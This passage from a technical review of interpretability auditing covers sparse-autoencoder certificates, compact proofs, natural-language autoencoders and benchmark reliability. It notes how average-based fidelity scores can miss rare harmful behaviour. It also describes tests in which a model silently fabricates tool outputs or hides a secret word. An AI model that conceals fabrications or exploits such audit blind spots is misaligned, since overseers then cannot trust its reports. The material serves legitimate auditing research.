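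They also report a stricter version that must hold for every possible pool of the same size at once. In this example, it adds 5.82 bits, for a total of 13.74. They acknowledge that ordinary certification doesn't need it, because they fix the pool before the test begins. An auditor should ask which version a certificate uses, since the two can differ this much on the same data.

### Which layers pass

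Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative, or non-vacuous, if it is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. They tested eight layers of this model on English web text. The table gives losses in bits and the top-1 agreement between the original model and the unrestricted proxy.

| Layer | Proxy's loss | Reconstruction gap | Inputs with missing features | Floor | Top-1 agreement |
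|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 1.4% | 25.24 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 2.0% | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 1.2% | 10.72 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 0.9% | 10.55 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 | 67.0% |

At layers 4 to 16, the floor is above the limit of 16.97 bits, so no amount of test data would let them pass. At layers 4, 8 and 12, the proxy's loss and the gap alone exceed the limit. At layer 16, those two terms add up to only 16.17 bits, and the penalty for missing features pushes the total over. A larger calibration set might bring layer 16's floor below the limit. At layer 30, increasing the calibration text from 0.28 million to 2.24 million tokens cut the share of inputs with missing features from 24.7% to 0.3%.

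To find out why the later layers do better, the researchers compared the original and reconstructed activations right after the substitution and several blocks later. At layers 4 and 8, the reconstruction was noticeably inaccurate, and the next one or two blocks amplified the error severely. At layers 24 to 30, the initial error was small and hardly grew. The later layers therefore have better reconstructions as well as a shorter path to the output.

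This pattern does not hold for every model. In GPT-2 Small, the certificates for six layers from 0 to 10 were close together, and only the stricter version varied much with depth. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal conclude that the effect of depth depends largely on how the model and its SAE were trained.

The test conditions may also have worsened the results for the early layers of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs were designed to use 192 active features, but the researchers kept only 64 so that all models had the same number. The number kept mattered a great deal at layer 30, where the SAE needed about 1,000 test sequences to pass the stricter version with 128 features and about 774,000 with 16. The failures at layers 4 to 16 therefore apply only to these SAEs with a third of their usual active features, and other SAEs might describe the same layers well.

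### What a pass is worth

A uniform guess is a very low bar for a language model. Llama-3-8B's loss on this text is 5.29 bits, so a certificate can be more than 11 bits worse than that and still pass.

Layer 20 passes, for example, although its proxy is a poor copy of the model. The proxy's most probable token matches the model's only 36% of the time. Its loss is 3.45 bits higher than the model's, so it gives the actual next token about an eleventh of the (smoothed) probability that the model does, on a geometric average. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which random guessing scores 25%, the original model scores 63.4% and the proxy 44.1%. An auditor who read features at this layer would be studying a description that omits much of what the model can do.

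Even layer 30 is less impressive than its certificate suggests. The gap of 0.915 bits (0.63 nats) is more than twice the largest splice cost in Delisle and Tan's table, although the two set-ups differ. The proxy also loses 5.2 percentage points on HellaSwag and 8.6 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

A failed certificate can be just as misleading, because the penalty for missing features is set for the worst case. In one experiment at layer 30, the researchers kept only features that had appeared at least 50 times in the calibration text. About 89% of test inputs then needed a missing feature. The formula added the full 16.97-bit penalty for each of these inputs, and the floor rose to 22.14 bits, well above the bar. Yet the restricted proxy's actual loss changed by only about 0.0001 bits, so the missing features hardly mattered for prediction.

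The auditor can also bound the model's loss more simply, without an SAE, by measuring it on the same test sequences and applying Hoeffding's inequality once. At layer 30's sample size, this gives a bound of 5.50 bits, compared with 7.92 for the certificate. The certificate will always be looser because it includes the reconstruction gap twice. The proxy's loss is already about 0.92 bits higher than the model's, and the formula adds the gap again. The certificate therefore cannot fall below roughly the model's own loss plus twice the gap.

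Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept that the direct limit is tighter, but reply that their certificate has a different purpose. It is meant to test whether the description retains enough information to support a conclusion about the original model. The direct limit bypasses the SAE, so it cannot show whether the SAE preserves the model's predictions. A direct limit on the proxy's loss would not show this either, because it would apply only to the proxy.

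That is a fair defence of the question, but the certificate's final number is not the best answer to it. Only the gap and the missing-feature rate carry information about the SAE, and the certificate adds them to a loss that mostly reflects how predictable the text is. An auditor can bound the gap alone, using an inequality proved in the derivation. For layer 30, the average gap on unseen text is at most 1.15 bits, with 95% confidence. The auditor can compare this bound with a tolerance chosen for the audit, which is a much more demanding test than whether the model beats a uniform guess.

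The guarantee also covers only text from the same source as the test sample, so a certificate from web text does not cover a coding agent's sessions. When the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens at random, the certificates got worse but still passed. They failed on entirely random tokens. A developer who chose the test sequences by hand would invalidate the guarantee, because it assumes random sampling.

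Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal claim only predictive fidelity, not that any feature is interpretable or plays a causal role. In one experiment, they kept the strengths of the active features but assigned them to the wrong features, using the same random rearrangement throughout. The reconstruction gap grew substantially in all three models they tested, so the SAE's predictions depend on which features are active. But they point out that a dictionary of features with no human meaning could produce the same result. An auditor therefore cannot use a certificate to check whether the label "missing attachment" is right.

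### Compact proofs

The SAE certificate rests on a random sample, so it always has some chance of being wrong. Two years earlier, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had tried to obtain guarantees by proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used a mechanistic explanation (an account of the algorithm that a model's weights carry out) to prove that the model's accuracy is at least some number *b*.

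Each proof combines a program that calculates *b* from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that *b* never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong explanation therefore cannot produce a false guarantee, although it can produce a useless one, such as an accuracy of at least 0%.

Without an explanation, the program has to run the model on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy but is impossible for any realistic model. An explanation allows the program to skip cases, for instance because the order of the inputs hardly matters. Where the explanation doesn't specify a value, the program uses the one that would lower accuracy most. A good explanation leaves few values unspecified, so it should give a short proof and a value of *b* close to the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues use the ratio of *b* to the true accuracy to measure how faithful the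 explanation is to the model.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward blocks. They trained each model to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check exhaustively. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

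The explanation is that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. A number's position barely matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy changed by at most 0.01 percentage points.

They wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Four of them show the main trade-off:

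| Proof | How it uses the explanation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Not at all | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Checks only simplified sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also treats sufficiently small numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, cruder arithmetic | The same | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Attention takes a weighted average of the tokens it reads, and the researchers use this to prove that a model that is right on all the relevant simplified sequences is also right on the full sequence. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points.

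The sub-cubic proof also groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst one in the group each time. It needs a sixteenth of the cubic proof's operations, but guarantees only 70.2% accuracy. The guarantee drops because the proof has to allow for failures that the explanation does not rule out, not because the models are less accurate.

The last two rows use the same explanation, but the more careful proof doubles the guarantee. The cruder proof takes the worst case of two quantities separately, although both depend on the same token and their worst cases may never occur together. A loose bound can therefore reflect a weak explanation or a crude proof, which makes it harder to grade explanations by tightness.

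The grade is more meaningful when the proof method stays the same. Some proofs replace the matrix that determines attention with its largest component. Gross and colleagues found that the guarantees were generally tighter for models in which this component was more dominant, which made the simplified account more accurate. Even for the strategy with the clearest trend, the component's dominance explained only about 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

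### Choosing between rival explanations

Compact proofs are most useful when two explanations of the same model both look plausible. For example, earlier researchers had given two different explanations of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed a third explanation that unified the two, and trained 100 networks to test it.

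Like the SAE certificate, their method compares the real model with a stand-in, here an idealized network that the program builds to follow the explanation exactly. For each input, the program calculates how far the correct answer's score leads the others in the idealized network, and an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ. If the lead exceeds that limit, the real network must also be right.

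One of the earlier explanations gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The new explanation gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, which took 0.75 seconds per network to compute, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the others. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not follow the proposed algorithm. Without those networks, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

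A more common way to test an explanation is to change part of a network and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that had been used to support the 0% explanation, this time on a network for which they knew it was false. The results again appeared to support the explanation, so the original interventions were weak evidence for it.

A tight guarantee is much stronger evidence, because it is hard to obtain by accident. But a loose guarantee does not show that the explanation is wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the 0% explanation contains genuine observations, and that their proof may have been too pessimistic about what it left open. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four approaches to interpretability against criteria from the philosophy of science. They consider compact proofs promising because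 they meet many of the criteria.

### Why the method has not reached large models

All of these networks are tiny, and the main obstacle to proving bounds for larger ones already appeared in the network that finds the largest of four numbers. The matrix that determines its attention is a product of four smaller matrices. Simplifying that product caused only a small error. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each of the four matrices separately, which would have shortened the proof. They could not explain how the four small errors would combine, so the proof had to assume the worst combination. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

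The researchers call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. In practice, random errors often partly cancel, but a proof cannot rely on that without a reason why the errors must cancel. The researchers suspect that often no short reason exists.

Later work has extended the method in small steps. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for a feed-forward block with the ReLU activation function, a component that earlier accounts of networks that add numbers had left unexplained. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses the need to write each proof by hand by setting out a general procedure for turning any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the activations at many layers from one shared set of features.

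The formula behind this procedure shows how errors compound. If *K* is the most by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input, then:

error after the layer ≤ *K* × error before the layer + new error at the layer

With *K* = 2 and one unit of new error at each layer, the bound after ten layers would be 1,023 units, even though the layers added only ten units in total. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that the method gives no useful guarantee for a whole model, even for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The paper obtains informative bounds only within single feed-forward layers.

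Much of the new error at each layer comes from features that act on the same neuron at once. In standard crosscoders, the strongest feature accounted on average for 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. A training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, which makes it more realistic to analyse one feature at a time. The errors were still too large for a proof about the whole model.

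Two other lines of work avoid the problem by proving less. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) looks for circuits that provably match a network on every input within a small region, such as slight variations of an image. The method connects the circuit and the full network to a shared input, then uses verification software to check whether any input in the region makes their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. Circuits found by standard methods, which test samples, could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input. This guarantee covers the worst case in the region, whereas the SAE certificate covers an average. But it doesn't cover inputs outside the region, and the experiments use standard image-recognition networks.

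The other approach gives up certainty. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, so that errors could cancel as they do in practice. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, does this for wide feed-forward networks, estimating their average loss from the weights alone with much less computation than running them on random inputs. So far, the method applies to untrained networks with random weights, and its estimates could be too high or too low.

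## Why a single fidelity score is not enough

Splice cost, FVE, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate all concern averages, so a rare behaviour hardly affects them. Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs at 1 token in 100,000 and the description omits it entirely, which raises the proxy model's loss by 5 nats at each such token. The mean loss rises by only 5/100,000 = 0.00005 nats. Delisle and Tan measured a splice cost of 0.089 nats for Llama-3.1-8B, about 1,800 times as large, so no auditor could detect the missing behaviour from the splice cost.

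The behaviour may not occur in the test text. Delisle and Tan's test text had at most about 33,000 tokens. If the behaviour is equally likely at every token, a sample of that size has a 72% chance of not containing it. The auditor would need about 300,000 tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Why SAEs miss rare features

The same arithmetic affects how SAEs learn, because training minimizes an average error and a rarely active feature contributes little to that average. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an earlier study of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the SAEs had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections. That study suggested that an SAE might need a billion features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

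Nobody has a complete list of a real model's features, so researchers cannot count how many an SAE has missed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active in each sample. The most common features appeared in about 1 sample in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. The team then trained SAEs of four designs, each with the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

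All four sparse autoencoder designs reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.71, so an auditor comparing them by FVE would have seen no difference. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

SAEs can also miss features that aren't rare. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but a related design closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 despite an FVE of about 0.67. The artificial data packed 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, and real activations may be easier to separate, so these recovery rates can't be applied to SAEs for language models. They still show that an SAE can miss almost every feature and have a respectable FVE.

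Korznikov and colleagues also tested real models, including Gemma-2-2B. They trained SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These SAEs explained only about 6% less of the variance than fully trained ones. Training could still determine up to 36% of each direction's squared length, but most of each direction remained random. If FVE were a good test of whether an SAE had found the model's own features, these SAEs should have scored lower.

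### What the reconstruction error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) follows a pattern. A good average is therefore less reassuring than it might be if the errors were random noise. They fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the original activation and tested it on held-out activations. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error. A similar test explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size. The SAEs were therefore consistently leaving out certain directions.

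A larger SAE may not fill these gaps. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on the same text and found that the larger and smaller ones mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. That part also raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, so the auditor can't treat it as harmless.

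Training on relevant text helps more. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B. The clinical SAEs had smaller reconstruction errors on clinical text, and those errors were harder to predict linearly, which suggests that the general SAEs had missed features they could have represented.

Muhamed and colleagues describe how to train such specialized SAEs. They start with a small set of texts on the subject, search a large corpus for similar passages, and fine-tune an existing SAE on what they find. In one experiment, they used 9,200 tokens of physics text to find a training set of 13.9 million tokens. The resulting SAE had features for a larger share of rare physics terms than one fine-tuned on general text.

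They also replace the ordinary average in the training objective with a tilted one. If *L* is the loss on an example and *t* is a positive number, then:

tilted loss = (1/*t*) × ln(mean of e^(*tL*))

The tilted loss approaches the ordinary mean as *t* approaches zero, and the largest loss as *t* grows. An auditor could also use it to summarize a test. If one token in 100,000 loses 5 nats and the others lose nothing, the ordinary mean is 0.00005 nats, but the tilted loss with *t* = 3 is 1.17 nats. Muhamed and colleagues note that an SAE trained with this loss covers more rare concepts but gives less precise control over each.

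Neither method removes the problem for claims of absence. The auditor has to know the subject to collect texts on it, and a hidden objective may concern something nobody thought to look for. The tilted loss can reflect only failures that occur in the sample.

Comparing SAEs by FVE can be particularly misleading when an audit covers several layers. *ReSAE* (2026) trains SAEs only on the part of each activation that a linear prediction misses. In Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs had a lower FVE than standard SAEs, but they harmed the model's predictions less when they replaced several layers at once.

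### Good reconstruction from false text

SAEs mainly leave things out, but NLA text can also contain false statements and still support a good reconstruction. Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, using the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as a judge. In one test, the judge saw only the NLA text and answered multiple-choice questions about the source text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense. It also picked the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates. In a separate test, the judge split the NLA text into assertions and compared each with the source.

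| Audited model | Classification questions answered correctly | Correct continuation chosen | Assertions unsupported or contradicted | Share of NLA text in such assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

NLA text can be useful even when it is mostly false, because it often gets the subject right and the details wrong. In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA text correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but it gave three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

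Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B to see how the text changes as reconstruction improves. They combined two measures into a confabulation index, where *R* is the share of assertions that are unsupported or contradicted, *D* is the number of writing defects per explanation, and a zero marks the value after the supervised stage:

index = ½ × (*R*/*R*₀ + *D*/*D*₀)

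Over the rest of training, the index rose along with FVE. The correlation was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

These correlations overstate the rise in false claims. The share of unsupported assertions rose by at most 11 percentage points, from a starting level of about two-thirds or higher. The number of writing defects, such as unfinished sentences and contradictions, roughly doubled or more. Most of the increase in the index therefore comes from worse writing. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will also correlate, even if neither causes the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate of false claims in their own NLAs. In both sets of results, FVE improved substantially while the text became no more accurate.

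The text became more informative about details. The judge answered questions whose answers differ between two similar passages, such as whether Alice lent Bob a book or Bob lent Alice one. Without any NLA text, it gave the right answer a probability of 50%. The probability rose to about 60–67%, depending on the model, with text from the end of the supervised stage, and to about 68–82% with text from later in training (both geometric averages).

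### What the confabulation rate measures

An assertion counts as supported if the source text states or implies it. The test therefore measures whether assertions agree with the text the model was reading, not whether they correctly describe what the model computed. Lek and colleagues exclude predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation because these can't be checked against the source, so a statement such as "the model suspects a test" would not count toward the score.

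The confabulation rate could mislead an auditor in either direction. A judge could have marked the mentions of Russian that appeared before Opus 4.6 switched languages as unsupported, although they reflected something real in the model. An NLA could also describe every source text accurately and still be wrong about the model's motives. A high confabulation rate is a good reason to distrust unconfirmed details, but it doesn't measure how often claims about motives are wrong. Each of those claims needs its own test.

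### How false text can reconstruct an activation

*How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) tests how much reconstruction depends on true statements. Zhang and Turner trained one natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another whose supervised stage used deliberately false descriptions written by Claude. After that stage, the normal NLA had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.61 and the other had 0.33. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 0.70 and 0.68, but 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were still implausible, meaning they did not fit the source text. In the normal NLA, reinforcement learning reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

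Reinforcement learning does remove some kinds of useless text. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every training description with a declaration that Carthage must be destroyed. The NLA stopped producing that sentence within 100 rounds of training. The text is limited to 150 tokens, so a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping reconstruction. A false statement that varies with the activation can survive training because it can help reconstruction.

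The false descriptions also contained some truth, because Claude almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, even when told to make everything else up. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the last paragraph of the normal descriptions, which concerns the final token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the FVE of these small NLAs may therefore come from a few accurate words about the end of the text. Zhang and Turner also suggest that the false statements might follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to decode.

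Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no description. Its FVE was 0.64, which suggests that a reconstructor can recover much of an activation from recent words alone. One of their NLAs, which read activations from 12 consecutive positions, reached about 0.8, but its text repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source on average, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. Copying the prompt can raise FVE without giving the auditor any information beyond the prompt. A developer who reports an NLA's FVE should also report the FVE a reconstructor achieves from the recent source text alone.

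### Information that cannot improve the reward

Some information cannot improve an NLA's reconstruction even if the reconstructor is perfect. Lek and colleagues show this for the usual case in which both the activation *H* and the reconstruction *u* have length 1. A given text is usually compatible with many activations. If μ is their average, the expected squared error is:

expected error = mean of ‖*H* − *u*‖² = 2 − 2(*u* · μ)

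The error is lowest when *u* points in the same direction as μ, the average of the compatible activations, and this minimum is 2 − 2‖μ‖. Because the minimum depends only on the average, the verbalizer gets no additional reward for a more informative text that rules out some activations but leaves their average unchanged.

Two texts can carry the same amount of information about an activation, yet only one may improve the reward. For example, an activation might be equally likely to point right, left, up or down in a plane. Without any text, the average is zero and the best error is 2. The text "horizontal" carries one bit of information because it rules out up and down, but the average of right and left is still zero, so the best error is still 2. The text "right or up" also carries one bit, but the average of the two remaining directions has a length of about 0.71, so the best error drops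 to about 0.59 and the reward improves.

FVE has the same limitation because it uses the same squared error. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and Lek and colleagues do not measure how often useful information leaves the average activation unchanged.

Their proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, replaces the reconstruction task with a denoising task. For each activation *x*, which they first rescale, they create a noisy version:

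*x*ₜ = *a*ₜ*x* + *b*ₜε, with *a*ₜ² + *b*ₜ² = 1

Here ε is random noise. The reconstructor receives the noisy activation and the text, and has to estimate the noise. The verbalizer's reward, summed over a range of noise levels, is higher when the text makes this easier. Suppose the true activation points right and the noise makes it look about equally close to right and up. The text "horizontal" helps because it rules out up. On average, the reward for this text is about 0.69 nats (ln 2) higher than for an uninformative one, which matches its one bit of information.

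The table compares Flow-NLA with the standard method on the three models Lek and colleagues trained. The behaviour prediction score measures how well the NLA text alone predicts whether the model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Model | Method | Classification | Behaviour prediction | Assertions unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
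| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA text contained fewer unsupported assertions in all three models and was about as useful, although behaviour prediction got slightly worse in two of them. But 61–73% of its assertions were still unsupported or contradicted. The method mostly prevented the deterioration that normally follows the supervised stage, and improved little on that stage's results. Its reward still depends on how well the text helps predict the activation, not on whether the text is true. Lek and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the improvement to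 the new reward alone, because of differences in how they ran the models.

### Tests closer to an auditor's work

Neither FVE nor the confabulation rate measures whether an NLA helps with an audit. Bazzani and Mossing built three tests that come closer to measuring this, using NLAs for Qwen3-8B.

The latent knowledge test covers facts that the model picks up from a text but cannot reliably report, such as a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B for these facts in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from NLA text than from the original document. The test works only if the model cannot reliably report the answer from the document. Claude Opus 4.8 answered much more accurately than Qwen3-8B from the documents alone, so auditors of more capable models will need harder questions.

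The hint test measures whether NLA text reveals why a model answered a question wrongly. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. The researchers then removed the last mark and asked again, to separate errors caused by the hint from errors the model would have made anyway. A judge read the NLA text and had to decide which kind of error each case was. The test used 438 cases of each kind.

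In the fabrication test, the model had to look something up with a broken tool. The researchers kept cases in which it reliably invented the answer without admitting it. They checked whether the NLA text indicated the fabrication, with phrases such as "mock license records". The judge wrongly flagged a fabrication in about 1% of the cases that had none. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

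The fabrication test helped show that the best way to read a transcript depends on what the auditor is looking for. To reduce the work of reading long transcripts, Bazzani and Mossing averaged neighbouring activations and described the average. This made fabrications easier to detect until the averaging window extended beyond the invented passage, because the signal was present throughout that passage. In models trained to keep a secret word, the signal appeared mostly at the start of the reply, so averaging diluted it.

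### When more training makes an NLA less useful

Bazzani and Mossing also repeated their evaluations during training. Every score improved greatly in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Between rounds 100 and 500, reconstruction kept improving, but two scores fell. One was for identifying the historical period of a book, and the other was for mathematics problems that the model had to answer without written reasoning. For the mathematics problems, a judge checked whether the NLA text mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula, and found one less often as training continued.

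Scores for the hint test and for bloggers' ages stayed roughly flat after round 100, while the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers injected into the activations. The researchers suggest that the flat scores may reflect how little information the activations contain about hints and age. Scores for mathematics and historical periods fell, and the researchers suspect that training replaced useful information with details that contributed more to reconstruction. They did not test these explanations directly, but the falling scores alone are a reason not to choose a checkpoint by FVE. An auditor should ask for results on relevant tests from the exact checkpoint that produced the text.

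Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring each NLA text from 1 to 9 on its claims about the source and what might come next. When they applied this reward throughout training, false claims became less common, but mainly because the text became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the standard NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting".

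The researchers got better results by adding the accuracy reward only for 50 extra rounds at the end. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, and a judge's vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The NLA became less sensitive to injected concepts, but the researchers found no other meaningful decline. They had instructed the judge neither to reward nor to penalize claims it could not check, including those about the model's inner state. The extra training therefore does not directly make claims about a model's motives more accurate, but readers who see that the checkable claims have improved may trust the claims about motives more than the evidence justifies.

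## Checking that the measures themselves are reliable

Every measure in an audit is partly random, because it samples examples and often trains small classifiers. If two descriptions get different scores, the auditor needs to know whether the difference comes from the descriptions or from this randomness. A measure can also be perfectly repeatable but have little to do with the quality of the descriptions.

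Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, because better reconstruction did not reliably make SAEs more useful in practice. Besides reconstruction, it includes these five tests:

- **Sparse probing** picks the few features most associated with a concept, such as French text, and measures how accurately a simple classifier recognizes the concept from those features alone.
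- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** takes a classifier that relies on an unwanted shortcut, such as using gender to predict profession, and measures how far switching off the features for gender corrects it.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the features most associated with one class, such as one profession, and measures whether the classifier for that class suffers more than the classifiers for other classes.
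- **Automated interpretation** has a language model label a feature, then measures how well a language model can predict from the label which texts activate that feature.
- **RAVEL** edits features to change one fact in the model's answers, such as which country Paris is in, and measures whether that fact changes while others, such as the language Parisians speak, stay the same.

SAEBench later gained sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

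### Five properties and three tests

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined these measures. Chanin is also a co-author of SAEBench. The paper lists five properties that a good measure should have:

1. The score rises with the SAE's true quality, where that is known.
2. The score improves as the SAE trains.
3. The score hardly changes when someone repeats the test on the same SAE with a new random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.
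4. Differences between SAEs are much larger than the score's random fluctuations.
5. The ranking of SAEs doesn't depend on minor settings of the test.

No single set of SAEs can test all five, so Chanin ran three tests: repeat runs on one SAE, synthetic data with known features, and SAEs saved at intervals during training.

For the repeat runs, Chanin tested a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with different seeds. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the table, *k* is the number of features the classifier uses, and "top" is the number of features the test switches off.

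| Measure | Coefficient of variation | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, *k* = 1 | 0.2% | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.2% | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 5 | 0.3% | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
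| RAVEL, intended change only | 2.8% | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, top 500 | 2.8% | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| SCR, top 10 | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, top 500 | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 50 | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The coefficient ranges from 0.2% to 23% here, but reached 39% for TPP at its usual setting of 10 features. The exercise covered four SAEs and took about 40 hours on one GPU and $30 in fees for automated interpretation, so neither computing time nor fees are a reason to skip repeat runs for SAEs of this size.

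RAVEL's overall score can look stable even when the two scores it averages vary from run to run. One measures whether the intended change was made, and the other measures whether other facts were left alone. Their standard deviations were 0.019 and 0.018, but the standard deviation of their average was only 0.001, so the two must have moved in opposite directions. An auditor who cares about side effects should look at the second score separately and allow for its larger noise.

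### The minimum reliable difference

The last column of the table shows how far apart two scores must be before an auditor can treat the difference as real, if each SAE has had only one run. Let *s* be the standard deviation over repeat runs. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of *s*√2. If *s* were known exactly, a 95% test would multiply this by 1.96. But an estimate from five runs is itself uncertain, so the test uses Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier to 2.78:

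minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

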